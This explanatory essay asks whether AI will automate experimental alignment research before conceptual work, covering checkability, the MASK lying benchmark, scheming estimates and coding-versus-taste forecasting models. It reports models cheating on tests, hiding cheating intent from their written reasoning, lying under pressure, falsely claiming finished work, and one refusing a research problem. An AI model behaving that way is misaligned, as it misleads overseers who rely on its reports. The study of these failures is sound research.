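# Will AI automate experimental alignment research before conceptual alignment research?

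## Experimental, formal and conceptual alignment work

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, and of determining whether they do. Determining this is a large part of the work because a system can pass every test its developers think of and still behave differently once deployed. Researchers train language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents) and measure how they behave, prove theorems about idealised agents, and argue about which dangers are real and what a solution would look like. AI systems now do a growing share of this work, so which parts they take over first has become a practical question. A common guess is that they will take over the experiments first and the arguing last.

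In experimental work, researchers settle questions mainly by running AI systems and measuring what happens. In 2025, for instance, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model not to show in its written reasoning that it intended to cheat on its tasks. The model kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention. Anyone with a similar model can check this result by repeating the training and counting how often the model cheats without saying so.

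Formal theory is research whose results are theorems, so readers can check the proofs step by step. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can assign probabilities to unproven mathematical statements well enough that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money against it while risking only a limited sum.

Conceptual work is research whose results can't be settled by experiment or proof, so people judge them mainly by thinking about them. For example, in 2019 Evan Hubinger and colleagues argued that training might produce a model that has a different goal from the one its developers intended and behaves well during training in order to keep that goal. No system existed at the time on which to test this, so readers had to judge the argument itself.

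*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) gives nearly the same definition, but applies it to questions instead of results. It counts a question as conceptual if no true answer is within reach and no widely accepted method exists for finding one, yet people can make progress by debating arguments. Free will qualifies, but mathematics does not. The paper adds that many subjects are mixtures. In the theory of voting, for example, whether a set of axioms contradicts itself is a mathematical question, while whether a formal definition faithfully captures the everyday notion of fairness is a conceptual one. Garrabrant's theorem is also a mixture, because its proof can be checked but does not establish whether "no bettor can exploit it" is the right account of good reasoning under uncertainty.

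### Two ways of drawing the line

Adam Shimi's *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (2021) divides the field by what researchers do. Conceptual research tries to clear up confusion about notions such as deception or power-seeking, and looks for approaches to the problems this reveals. Applied research tests those ideas in experiments and adapts existing fields, such as deep learning, to alignment. Shimi was concerned with publishing and recruitment rather than automation. Machine-learning conferences had started to accept applied papers but almost never conceptual ones, and people who disagreed about where to publish "alignment research" often had different kinds of research in mind. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then the best-known organization for conceptual work, asked where software experiments on unorthodox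 AI designs would belong. Shimi replied that the division classifies research rather than researchers, so the experiment in such a project is applied and the rest is conceptual.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith sorts research by how people can evaluate the results. In some domains, they only have to check whether a number went up. In what Carlsmith calls normal science, they ask fuzzier questions, such as whether an experiment was interesting or a hypothesis fits the data, but they can keep testing their answers with experiments. He also puts mathematics in this category because its methods of checking are so strong. The rest is conceptual research, which people judge by thinking and arguing about it, without ever getting to see the right answer.

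Relativity shows how much the two ways of classifying research can differ. It was a major conceptual breakthrough in the sense that Einstein produced it mostly by thinking. But Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research, because physicists could check the derivations and astronomers could check the predictions.

A piece of work can therefore change category over time. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed making AI systems safer by having two of them debate in front of a human judge. The proposal was conceptual when it appeared, because models could not yet hold such a debate in ordinary language, but researchers have since run experiments on it. Under Carlsmith's distinction, the category depends on whether a test is available by the time somebody has to decide whether to rely on the work.

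For predicting automation, it is more useful to divide alignment research by how easily it can be evaluated than by how much imagination it takes. Developers improve an AI system at a task by telling its good attempts from its bad ones, first in training and later when choosing which outputs to keep. The imagination behind an attempt does not directly affect this process. Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating experimental alignment research early because it is easier to evaluate, but this leaves open how large the gap in speed will be.

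Both lines differ from the familiar one between theory and experiment, because "theory" covers both theorems and arguments about threats that nobody has yet observed. A proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, can verify a theorem completely. The best check on an argument about an unobserved threat is careful reading, and careful readers disagree. If ease of checking decides what AI systems learn to do well, they could become good at proving theorems years before they become good at making such arguments, and before they become good at much laboratory work. A claim that AI has become good at theory is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies which kind. Shimi and Carlsmith both classify Garrabrant's paper as conceptual, which fits its purpose but obscures the fact that a machine could check most of its pages.

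### Inside one experiment

Research projects also mix experimental, formal and conceptual work. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, is a first attempt to list what AI researchers spend their time on, and it includes more than sixty tasks in six categories. Here it is enough to divide research into five steps: framing the problem, coming up with an approach, implementing it, analysing the results and writing them up.

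*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models lie. (A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule.) A good deal of the paper is problem framing, which means choosing what question to ask and what would count as an answer. Many earlier tests of "honesty" had scored whether a model's answers were true, so a model that knew more looked more honest. Ren and colleagues instead needed definitions that they could not get from measurement. They defined a lie as a statement that differs from what the model believes, made with the intent that somebody accept it. They then had to define belief, and chose the answer a model gives when nothing pushes it to deceive, provided that its answers to related questions agree.

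Each test item contains a factual proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, together with a prompt that gives the model a reason to misstate it and some neutral questions about the same fact. If the two sets of answers conflict, that counts as a lie. Ren and colleagues therefore excluded prompts that could cause a conflict without the model lying. A prompt that cites "new evidence" might change what the model believes, and an openly fictional setting might produce a falsehood with no intent to deceive anyone.

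Most of the work was implementation. The team collected 1,500 human-written examples and ran 30 models on them. They asked each model the neutral question three times, added two indirect questions when the proposition was yes-or-no, and used another language model to extract what each reply asserted. They also labelled 150 examples by hand, and the automatic pipeline agreed with those labels 86.4% of the time. Rates of lying among the ten models they list ranged from 26.6% to 63%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to have more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) and to be less honest (−0.60).

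Even the writing involved a conceptual step. The data showed that models under pressure contradict what they say when asked neutrally. Concluding that models lie is a stronger claim, and it is only as sound as the definitions from the first stage.

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind discuss how to test a tool for detecting strategic deception, where a system acts in order to plant a false belief. Such a test needs examples that are certainly deceptive and others that are certainly honest, and they argue that nobody has enough of them. A model may be playing a deceptive character because the prompt seemed to ask for one, and they cite an item from MASK that is ambiguous in this way. A prompt may also have changed the model's belief, in which case the false statement was sincere. Or the behaviour may be a reflex,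 like that of a dog that whines at the door to get into the garden. The dog has misled its owner about needing the toilet, but it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One could test this by seeing what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical, and Smith and colleagues recommend similar tests for models. MASK was built to measure how often models lie, which is easier than certifying single cases of strategic deception.

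Some of this can be tested by experiment. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) examines whether the probabilities a model states are beliefs that drive its choices, and derives a test from decision theory. If the model's action *a* is based on its real degree of belief *P*, then *a* should be independent of the true state of affairs *θ* once *P* is known. Researchers can therefore substitute the stated probability for *P* and check whether the independence holds. If the action still helps to predict the truth, the model was acting on something it had not reported. The test turns a question in the philosophy of mind into a statistical one, but someone still has to decide whether a language model is well described as a near-rational decision-maker.

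So an AI agent could make the middle of a project like MASK ten times faster and leave the beginning and end about as slow as before. The project would still rightly count as experimental work, since its results came mainly from running the models.

### What "before" means

Uplift is how many times faster or more productive work becomes with AI. Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, distinguishes serial from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, while a parallel uplift of 3 means that it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. The difference matters for conceptual work, where one long line of thought may be hard to divide among several people.

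Speeding up one stage of a project also speeds up the whole project by less. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and nothing can replace the other half, then in the strictest case that Kwa models, instantaneous coding would only double output. The ceiling is 1/(1 − *β*), where *β* is the share of time that coding took. Experiments also need chips. By a rule of thumb that Kwa takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, the people in an AI company must work about 3.5 times as fast to double the speed of its research as a whole. Conceptual work uses hardly any computation, so a faster thinker there gets nearly the full benefit. Carlsmith makes the related point that conceptual work might be easier to automate than experimental work, partly because it does not have to wait for experiments.

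Research taste lies between coding and framing. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines it as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret their results, but measures only the experimental part, with the problem given. If a human expert needs 20 hours of computing to reach some score and a model directing the same kind of experiments needs 10, the model has twice the expert's taste by this measure. A model can have good taste in this sense without knowing which problems are worth an expert's time.

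More exactly, the question about order is whether uplift is larger in experimental alignment work than in conceptual alignment work while people still do a real share of both, counting only output as good as that of the best human researchers. The quality condition is needed because a language model that writes fifty pages of alignment argument in an afternoon would otherwise count as an enormous speed-up. But applying it requires somebody to judge whether the fifty pages are good, and for conceptual work that judgement is slow and contested. Uplift in conceptual work is therefore harder to measure than uplift in experimental work, whatever its true size.

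Automation goes further than uplift. Epoch AI rates tasks from 0 to 5, where 2 means that AI gives meaningful help while a person leads, 4 that it completes most of the task from a high-level request, and 5 that it needs little or no human involvement. AI could reach level 2 early in conceptual work, as a discussion partner, and experimental work could still be the first to reach level 5.

*rTaste* (2026) reports that, as of late 2026, AI agents can carry a research project from idea to written report. It also cites studies where such agents failed to finish experiments, reported results that did not match their own code, or misjudged when they had enough evidence. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately made the eight problems in TasteVal easy to verify. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 refused to work on one of them, and on the other seven it beat the best human attempts with a taste multiplier of 2.25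 (95% interval 1.16 to 4.29). In alignment itself, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had agents search for training methods against ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy, and the agents found methods that reduced every one. People had chosen the faults and the benchmarks beforehand, such as MASK for deception.

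## The argument from checkability

Chen and colleagues set agents to work on known alignment faults, and the agents could try method after method because each attempt received a score. The team warns that its results may not carry over to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. That warning reflects the main theoretical reason to expect AI to speed up experiments more than ideas, which is that the two differ in checkability. Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can tell good research output from bad. Developers can use a check to train a model or to pick the best of many attempts, and an agent can use one to find its own mistakes as it works.

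### What a check is good for

Training depends on checks most directly in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. Developers collect problems whose answers a program can test, such as an equation with a known solution or code that must pass a set of tests. The model writes, say, sixteen attempts at one problem, and the program marks each 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm then makes attempts that scored above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In a simple version, if three of the sixteen pass, the average is 3/16, so each passing attempt gets a weight of +13/16 and each failing one a weight of −3/16. The model then moves on to the next problem, and the process repeats many thousands of times.

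The algorithm uses only the marks, so it reinforces an attempt that passes by a trick as strongly as one that solves the problem properly. If the program gives all sixteen attempts the same mark, the model learns nothing from them.

Steven Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) compares this with AlphaZero, a program that could keep improving at chess because a built-in simulator always showed who had won. A proof assistant such as Lean provides a similar check for mathematics, but nothing does so for moral philosophy, military strategy or the question of how to deploy very capable AI well. Developers hope that habits of reasoning learned on checkable problems will carry over to the rest. Byrnes thought they had carried over to new science and mathematics problems, but had heard that they had not helped with poetry, where the models got slightly worse. The poetry report was hearsay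 about the first models of this kind, so it is weak evidence now. But the size of the gap between experimental and conceptual work depends heavily on how well these habits transfer.

Selection, in which a model writes many candidate solutions and people keep the ones that pass a check, needs no further training. Suppose each attempt independently has a 5% chance of success. With a perfect check, the chance of finding at least one success among fifty attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. With no check, someone has to pick an attempt at random, and the chance of picking a success stays at 5% however many attempts there are. Cheap AI labour is therefore much more valuable where people can check its output well.

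Real checks reject some sound results and accept some unsound ones. Suppose 50 of 1,000 candidate results are sound, and a checker accepts 45 of those 50. If it also accepts 2% of the 950 unsound results, or 19, about 70% of what it accepts is sound. If it accepts 30% of them, or 285, only about 14% is sound. Even though the checker in the second case rejects 70% of unsound results, they still outnumber sound ones by about six to one among those it accepts, because they outnumbered them by nineteen to one at the start.

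In general, if *p* is the share of candidates that are sound, *s* the rate at which the checker accepts sound ones and *f* the rate at which it accepts unsound ones, the sound share of the accepted results is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). What matters about the checker is the ratio *s*/*f*, which is 45 in the strict case and 3 in the lax one. Repeating a lax check helps, provided that each repetition makes its mistakes independently:

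| Check | Sound results accepted (of 50) | Unsound results accepted (of 950) | Share of accepted results that are sound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepts 2% of unsound work | 45 | 19 | 70% |
| Accepts 30% of unsound work | 45 | 285 | 14% |
| The 30% check, twice | about 41 | about 86 | 32% |
| The 30% check, four times | about 33 | about 8 | 81% |

If the four reviewers share a blind spot, though, the fourth may wave through the same 285 bad results as the first.

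Better candidates help as well. With the lax checker, 44% of all candidates would have to be sound for 70% of the accepted ones to be sound. So a weak check does not rule out automation, but it does require a model that already produces good candidates. Developers can't make up for a worse model by generating many attempts and filtering them.

Checks also let an agent catch errors partway through a job. If a project takes fifty steps and the agent gets each one right 98% of the time, it completes the whole project correctly only about 36% of the time. If a check catches nine errors in ten and the agent repairs what it catches, the figure rises to about 90%. Errors in code often cause a crash, a failed test or an absurd number, though some go unnoticed. A bad step in an argument about the motives of future AI systems causes no crash or failed test.

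### How well people can check each kind of research

Carlsmith's three categories (raising a number, normal science and conceptual research) amount to a ranking by how good the available checks are. Capabilities research, which tries to make AI systems more capable, has the cleanest numbers, such as a language model's error in predicting text. Alignment research has some numbers too. Researchers can count how often a model flatters its users or cheats on its tests, and try to reduce the count.

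Normal science mostly lacks a single score, and Carlsmith attributes its good record to experiments, which test ideas against data, and to formal methods such as mathematical derivation. Fields where these are weak have a worse record. Neuroscientists have limited access to the brain, economists often can't run controlled experiments, and physicists have trouble settling disputes between theories that make no testable predictions. Experimental alignment research looks strong by this standard. Researchers can inspect and alter a model's insides and rerun it at computer speed, often with less computing power than capabilities experiments need. The advantage in computing power could disappear if ordinary pretraining, the expensive first stage of building a language model, turned out to produce deceptive systems, because researchers would have to run many versions of it to find one that didn't.

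People have a poor record of settling conceptual questions by argument alone, but Carlsmith doesn't overstate the problem this poses for automation. The immediate task is only to recognise work as good as that of the best human researchers, which is easier than recognising the truth. Philosophers, for example, often agree that a paper is good while disagreeing about whether it is right. Carlsmith also found the leading models of 2025 better at philosophy than most smart undergraduates, and wrote that it wasn't yet clear whether conceptual work would be much harder to automate in practice.

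The worry is that a model may learn to exploit its readers' biases or find a way to get a good mark without doing the work. Both raise *f*, the rate at which unsound work gets through. Readers may also not understand an output well enough to judge it. In the extreme case, they accept sound and unsound work at the same rate, so *s*/*f* falls to 1 and they learn nothing about the work's quality from reading it.

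Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, someone can work through the derivations or find out who wrote and reviewed it. People usually combine the two. For example, a detective who hears a detailed and consistent alibi takes the detail as evidence that it is true, but only because the suspect probably couldn't invent a false story that good. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

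In the calculation, *f* therefore depends on who supplies the work as well as on the checker. A code reviewer who catches most accidental bugs may miss the ones that a colleague has hidden on purpose. Human researchers probably get by with mediocre checks on each other's arguments in large part because they have reason to think that their colleagues are trying to be right. That kind of evidence is harder to get about an AI system.

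Researchers can try to get evidence about a model's performance on work people can't grade by studying how the model generalises. If people can grade physics problems of difficulty 1 and 2 but not 3, they can train a model on the first level, test it on the second, and use the result as evidence about the third. They can also look inside the model for signs of what it is trying to do. Neither method is secure against a model that deliberately manipulates the evidence. Another approach is to use AI to help check the output, for example by having models debate a claim in front of a judge, or by splitting an evaluation into small pieces. Carlsmith doubts that this would always be enough, since a large crowd of untrained workers probably couldn't evaluate new string theory, however small the pieces. But much of the work on these methods is experimental, which is why Carlsmith wants to automate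 experimental research first and use it to help with the rest.

### Conceptual thinking inside ordinary science

Commenters on Carlsmith's essay questioned how separate the categories are. One had looked up how long cells take to reabsorb small neurotransmitter molecules and found that some sources gave about 1 millisecond and others about 10. By this commenter's account, the 1-millisecond figure came from measuring how quickly the molecules left the gap between two nerve cells and assuming that they were reabsorbed, when most had drifted away. Repeating either experiment would only confirm its number, so a researcher who trusted only repeatable measurements would conclude that biology is messy. Finding the mistake requires asking whether the experiment measured what the experimenters thought it did.

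John Wentworth, in *All of johnswentworth's Comments + Replies*, goes further and assumes by default that the researchers behind any empirical machine-learning paper are not measuring what they think they are. This is his prior, not a finding, but the doubts about whether MASK's items really capture lying are of the same kind. If ordinary science depends this much on conceptual thinking, then feedback from experiments won't by itself produce a good AI scientist, unless training on that feedback also improves conceptual thinking.

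Carlsmith agreed that normal science is full of conceptual thinking, but pointed back to relativity, where other scientists could check the result. If an AI system suggested that the molecules drift away before cells can reabsorb them, biologists could plausibly test the suggestion.

The commenter was not satisfied, because being able to test a suggestion helps only if the system makes it. A reader can usually verify a model's claim that a paper is missing a key idea, but not a claim that nothing is missing. The commenter had already run into this problem when language models praised a theory without mentioning its central confusion.

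This objection reveals a gap in the calculation above, which counts only the candidates that somebody put forward. Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same problem. Nobody can verify that a proposed neural network design is the best one a model could have suggested, but developers can still measure whether it beats the old one. Carlsmith was looking for reasons why alignment would be harder to automate than other research, and general doubts about training methods apply to both. The commenter roughly agreed, and expected companies to want AI that is good at conceptual thinking because they need it for ordinary science.

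That agreement weakens the case for a large gap. If experimental work needs conceptual thinking, AI may have to become good at both before it can do either to a high standard. Carlsmith proposes planting subtle mistakes in conceptual work and testing whether people who can't find them alone can find them with AI help. This would partly measure what models overlook, but only for the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant.

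### Judgement without outside evidence

Byrnes's distinction between two ways of judging ideas poses a stronger challenge to the argument. People can use new external evidence, or they can use discernment, a sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what they already know. Human mathematicians built modern mathematics without proof assistants. They relied on discernment, which improved with practice even though nobody gave them the right answers. Byrnes compares evidence to the fuel of research and discernment to its engine and steering wheel.

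If AI systems can acquire discernment in the same way, they could make progress on alignment arguments that experiments can't test, and checkability would matter less than it seems to. In January 2025 Byrnes judged that public models lacked an important part of this discernment because they could notice that an idea was incoherent but could not permanently revise what they knew as a result, so their insights didn't accumulate across conversations. That judgement is too old to be strong evidence about the models of late 2026. The distinction between noticing a flaw and permanently learning from it is still useful, because it identifies what an AI system would need for the argument from checkability to no longer apply to it.

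One commenter on Carlsmith's essay used the same distinction to explain why bad ideas are discarded in science but persist in philosophy. In science, the commenter argued, people with good discernment often work out what is going on from hints, then collect more and more direct evidence until everyone else has to accept it, as happened with plate tectonics. Philosophers have no such evidence to collect, so those who are wrong keep their reputations, rise in their departments and hire others like themselves.

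On this view, some people may be able to tell good conceptual work from bad, but others can't tell who those people are. An AI company that wanted to train a model on expert ratings of alignment arguments would face this problem as soon as it had to choose the experts. Carlsmith also points out that alignment researchers disagree about which existing work is good, so a promise of research at the level of the best human experts leaves open who picks the experts.

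### Missing final measures

Even a fuzzy task can become checkable if it eventually affects something measurable. Charlie Griffin's note for colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), gives the example of a document on company culture. Nobody can score the document directly, but it should eventually affect profits. Similarly, nobody can easily say whether an idea for improving AI capabilities is good, but it will eventually raise some benchmark score or fail to.

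Griffin argues that such feedback must also be safe to collect, and that safer feedback tends to be less direct. A company could train a trading system on a pretend portfolio, then on a real one, then on the value of a whole business. Each step gives more direct feedback at more financial and legal risk, but the steps are gradual and the company can learn from a failure. For alignment, the most direct test would be to deploy a possibly misaligned superintelligence and see whether catastrophe follows. The safe tests are all indirect, and Griffin thinks it might be unwise to train on one of them, asking whether research looks good to human readers.

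A year earlier, a commenter on Carlsmith's essay had similarly argued that people can ultimately test capabilities research against revenue, or the output of chip factories and power stations, and can try again if they fail, but can evaluate alignment only by fallible judgement. The commenter concluded that capabilities research might be easier to automate as a matter of logic, however much effort went into automating alignment. Carlsmith thought this very possible.

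This comparison is between alignment and capabilities, so it doesn't directly settle whether AI will automate experimental alignment research before conceptual research. But it does show that experimental alignment work is harder to check than it looks. Anyone can check whether a training method lowered a model's rate of lying on a benchmark, but the results don't show whether the method would make a much more capable system honest.

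Griffin thinks the main question is whether alignment researchers can find tasks whose feedback is both reasonably safe and reasonably direct. Much depends on how smoothly AI systems change from one generation to the next. If each generation resembles the last, experiments on today's models are decent evidence about their successors, and the benchmark number is more informative.

### Errors that nobody catches

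In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), also at the AI Security Institute, examine this problem across a whole research programme. They present an argument but no new experiments. They call a task crisp if experts reliably agree on whether it succeeded, as with a proof or the code for an experiment, and fuzzy if the criteria are unclear. Fuzziness alone is tolerable. For example, people can't easily say what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but they recognise one when they see it, so their ratings are good training data. The dangerous tasks are both fuzzy and hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement about them is systematically flawed.

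Bowkis and colleagues place writing among the tasks that people can supervise well. A model's excellent essays are therefore little reason to trust its conclusions about what an experiment implies.

They describe a programme in which AI agents and people together estimate how likely the next generation of agents is to be scheming, which means pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help to produce the estimate for the following generation. A lot of this work is crisp, but somebody has to judge how much a test on a weaker or contained system reveals about a stronger one, and to combine many studies into a single probability.

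Combining studies can go wrong even if every study is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence against scheming but share an assumption about how models behave. To use invented numbers, suppose that the chance of scheming starts at 20%, that an honest system always passes each paper's test, and that a scheming one has a 50% chance of passing each. If the tests are independent, ten passes lower the chance of scheming to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, in which case a scheming system also passes all ten tests. The same ten passes then lower the chance only to about 1 in 41, which is a hundred times higher, and a reader could not find this difference in any one paper.

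Human researchers make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the mistakes of AI agents to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents will also make some errors that no person would make, so reviewers won't look for them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being tested that it is in a test. Agents with the same weights and training data are likely to share blind spots, so one agent is a poor independent reviewer of another. Agents can also produce so much research that human reviewers tire and start to skim.

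As evidence that current models produce misleading work, they cite developers' reports from April 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. These figures show models passing off failure as success, but they support only part of the argument, because the developers knew the tasks were impossible and could count every case. Undetected errors are hard to count, so the central claim rests more on reasoning about incentives than on data.

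Scientists have usually been able to correct undetected errors by continuing their research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiment and then Einstein's theory led them to abandon the idea. Alignment researchers may not have decades to correct a mistake, since an overconfident estimate could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

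The judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues arise inside experimental programmes, when people choose what to measure and decide what the measurements mean. The argument from checkability therefore gives good reason to expect that AI will carry out experiments well before it can reliably interpret them, but weaker reason to expect that it will take over whole experimental projects before it can help with conceptual ones.

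### What would count against the argument

If checkability determines the order of progress, AI should improve first at tasks with an automatic score or a formal proof, later at open-ended experimental work, and last at arguments that no available test can check. Within a single project, AI should help most with implementation and least with framing the question and drawing conclusions. In conceptual work, the volume of AI writing should grow much faster than the amount of it that is sound.

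Seeing AI automate experimental alignment research first would not show that checkability was the cause. David Africa lists five properties that determine how quickly AI automates a research task: how easily results can be verified, how well specified the task is, how fast and tight its feedback loop is, how much training data exists for it, and how many fields it draws on. Routine programming does well on nearly all of these, while alignment philosophy does badly on most. A better test would be to take two similar conceptual questions, invent a good check for one, and see whether AI gets better at that one sooner.

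Strong transfer would do the most damage to the argument. If models trained mainly on checkable problems improved just as quickly at conceptual ones, the lack of a check would hardly matter. Essays that readers admire can't establish such transfer, because a weak check rewards them whether or not they are right. Bowkis and colleagues suggest better tests, using tasks that an expert can judge but a novice can't, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ends, so that the researchers know the outcome but the model doesn't. If models judged the direction and meaning of such projects as well as they wrote the code for them, little of the predicted gap would remain.

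The gap could also close if choosing and interpreting experiments turned out to take up most of the time in experimental work.

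## Forecasting models that put coding before research taste

Anyone forecasting when AI research will be automated has to estimate how much it depends on choosing and interpreting experiments. If people still do that work, faster coding only gets them results sooner. Some forecasting models therefore treat coding and research taste as separate skills and have AI master coding first. These models describe capabilities research, not alignment research, but they quantify an order that the argument from checkability leaves vague.

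### The milestones of AI 2027

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a scenario in which AI comes close to automating all coding in early 2027. Superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best people at every cognitive task, follows within about a year. When they published the scenario in April 2025, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year, though their median forecasts were later.

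The scenario has two earlier milestones, the superhuman coder and the superhuman AI researcher, and Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) put the coder first. *Timelines Forecast* defines it as a system with which a company, using 5% of its computing budget, could run thirty times as many agents as it has research engineers, each finishing coding tasks thirty times as fast as its best engineer. Those tasks include implementing an experiment but exclude thinking of it or deciding its priority. Lifland and Jurkovic didn't require the coder to have research taste, but they guessed that the first such system would have at least as much as a median researcher at a frontier company.

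The superhuman AI researcher also had to match the company's best researchers, again with thirty times the numbers and speed. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the spacing of the scenario's milestones drew on a separate forecast of takeoff, the period from automated coding to superintelligence.

These early forecasts were fragile. To estimate how much AI would speed up progress before it could do all the coding, Lifland and Jurkovic interpolated between the present speed-up and the speed-up with a superhuman coder. If the speed-up was 1.1-fold at the start and 8.5-fold at the end, their intended formula gave 1.87-fold at the halfway point, but a bug made the code return 3.06-fold. The bug moved their model's median date by about nine months.

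### Three stages in the AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* replaced these forecasts with one simulation. With Eli Lifland's median settings, the forecast arrival of a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. Changes in the modelling contributed more to this delay than new evidence did. About two of the five years came from modelling a smaller effect of AI on research before coding is fully automated, and another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need.

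The first stage ends with the automated coder, which could replace a leading AI project's entire coding staff while using 5% of the project's computing power. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste would be as valuable as that of a staff in which everyone was as good as the best researcher. The new definition drops the requirement of thirtyfold numbers and speed. In the third stage, AI systems improve their successors without human researchers, perhaps reaching superintelligence.

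To estimate when the automated coder would arrive, the forecasters extrapolated METR's measurements of time horizons. An AI model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes 80% of the time. The forecasters then had to guess how long a horizon an AI would need to replace a coding staff. They also assumed that each doubling of the horizon takes less progress than the last, since AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length. Removing that assumption from Daniel Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model delayed the automated coder by five years, to 2034.

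### How coding, computing power and taste combine

The model measures capability by effective compute, the computing power that developers would need to train an equally good system with today's methods. As effective compute grows, the share of coding tasks that AI can do rises along an S-shaped curve, and programmers move to the tasks that remain. If AI did half of all coding tasks at no cost, the project would have 2.8 times its original coding labour by the model's formula.

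Coders working in parallel get in each other's way, so the model takes the square root of coding labour. A hundredfold increase in labour is worth only a tenfold increase in speed. The model then combines this speed, *L*, with computing power for experiments, *C*, to get the rate *X* at which the project completes experiments:

*X* = (*w* *C*ʳ + (1 − *w*) *L*ʳ)¹ᐟʳ, with *r* = −0.155

Here *w* is the weight on computing power, and *C* is computing power raised to the exponent 0.65, because extra chips also bring diminishing returns. Since *r* is negative, neither coding nor computing power can fully replace the other, so a project with a fixed number of chips eventually reaches a ceiling even with unlimited coders.

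Taste, *T*, enters by multiplication. Research effort is *T* × *X*, so a project whose experiments are each worth twice as much gets twice as much from the same coders and chips. Effort then improves the software's efficiency, *S*:

growth rate of *S* = *T* *X* / *S*ᵈ

The exponent *d* sets how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. Better software raises effective compute, which makes AI better at both coding and research taste, and these gains help improve the software further.

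The model rates the median researcher's taste at 1 and that of a researcher at the 99.9th percentile at 3.7, meaning that each experiment the latter selects is worth 3.7 times as much. The logarithm of taste follows a bell curve. As effective compute grows, AI moves up the same scale and takes over from the researchers it surpasses. The early gains are small. If an AI with median taste made the decisions of everyone in the bottom half, the company's average taste would rise by only about 12%.

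The AI Futures Project says plainly that only some of the model's values come from data and the rest are intuitive guesses:

| Quantity | Value in December 2025 | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doubling time of the time horizon | 5.5 months | METR's measurements, plus judgement about the current trend |
| 80% time horizon of an automated coder | 3 years (Kokotajlo) | Guess |
| Speed-up from unlimited coding labour | 2 to 201 (90% interval) | Estimates for a situation that nobody has observed |
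| Taste at the 99.9th percentile | 3.7 times the median | Judgement |
| Growth of AI taste | 0.25 doublings per doubling of effective compute | How fast AI passed through the human range on other measures |
| Difficulty exponent *d* | 0.32 | Estimate of how fast improvements get harder to find |

The taste scale is especially uncertain above the human range. A survey with twelve responses suggested that taste rises by a roughly constant factor per standard deviation between the median researcher and the top ones. If that pattern continued, an AI nine standard deviations above the median would pick experiments about fifty times as valuable as the median researcher's. The model caps taste, which slows this growth, but human data can't show whether taste that good is possible.

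### A hundred times as much coding labour

Suppose coding labour rises a hundredfold while computing power stays fixed. Set today's *L* and *C* to 1, so that *L* becomes 10. The weight *w* depends on how much unlimited coding labour would speed up research. A twentyfold ceiling, the middle of the model's range on a logarithmic scale, implies *w* = 0.63. Then

*X* = (0.63 + 0.37 × 10⁻⁰·¹⁵⁵)^(−1/0.155) ≈ 2.1

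A hundred times the coding labour therefore gives about twice the research effort if taste stays the same. If AI also reaches the taste of a 99.9th-percentile researcher (3.7) and makes all the decisions, taste rises by a factor of 3.7/1.09, or 3.4, and research effort becomes 7.2 times its original level. The 1.09 is the approximate average human taste, which is slightly above the median because a few researchers are much better than the rest.

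| Ceiling on the speed-up from coding alone | Effort with 100 times the coding labour | The same, with top human taste |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 2.1 | 7.2 |
| 201 | 3.3 | 11.1 |

In the middle case, a project with unchanged taste would need roughly ten million times its original coding labour to get the same 7.2-fold increase. The figure depends on a formula that the forecasters never fitted to anything so extreme, but it explains why they focus on taste once AI can do the coding.

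Better taste could keep speeding up progress by itself only if it improved faster than research got harder. With Lifland's median settings, AI taste doubles after about four doublings of software efficiency, by which time further improvements are 2.4 times as hard. Twice the taste doesn't quite make up for this, so the next doubling of efficiency takes about 20% longer. In 38% of simulations, taste improves quickly enough that each doubling comes faster than the last.

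### Revisions during 2026

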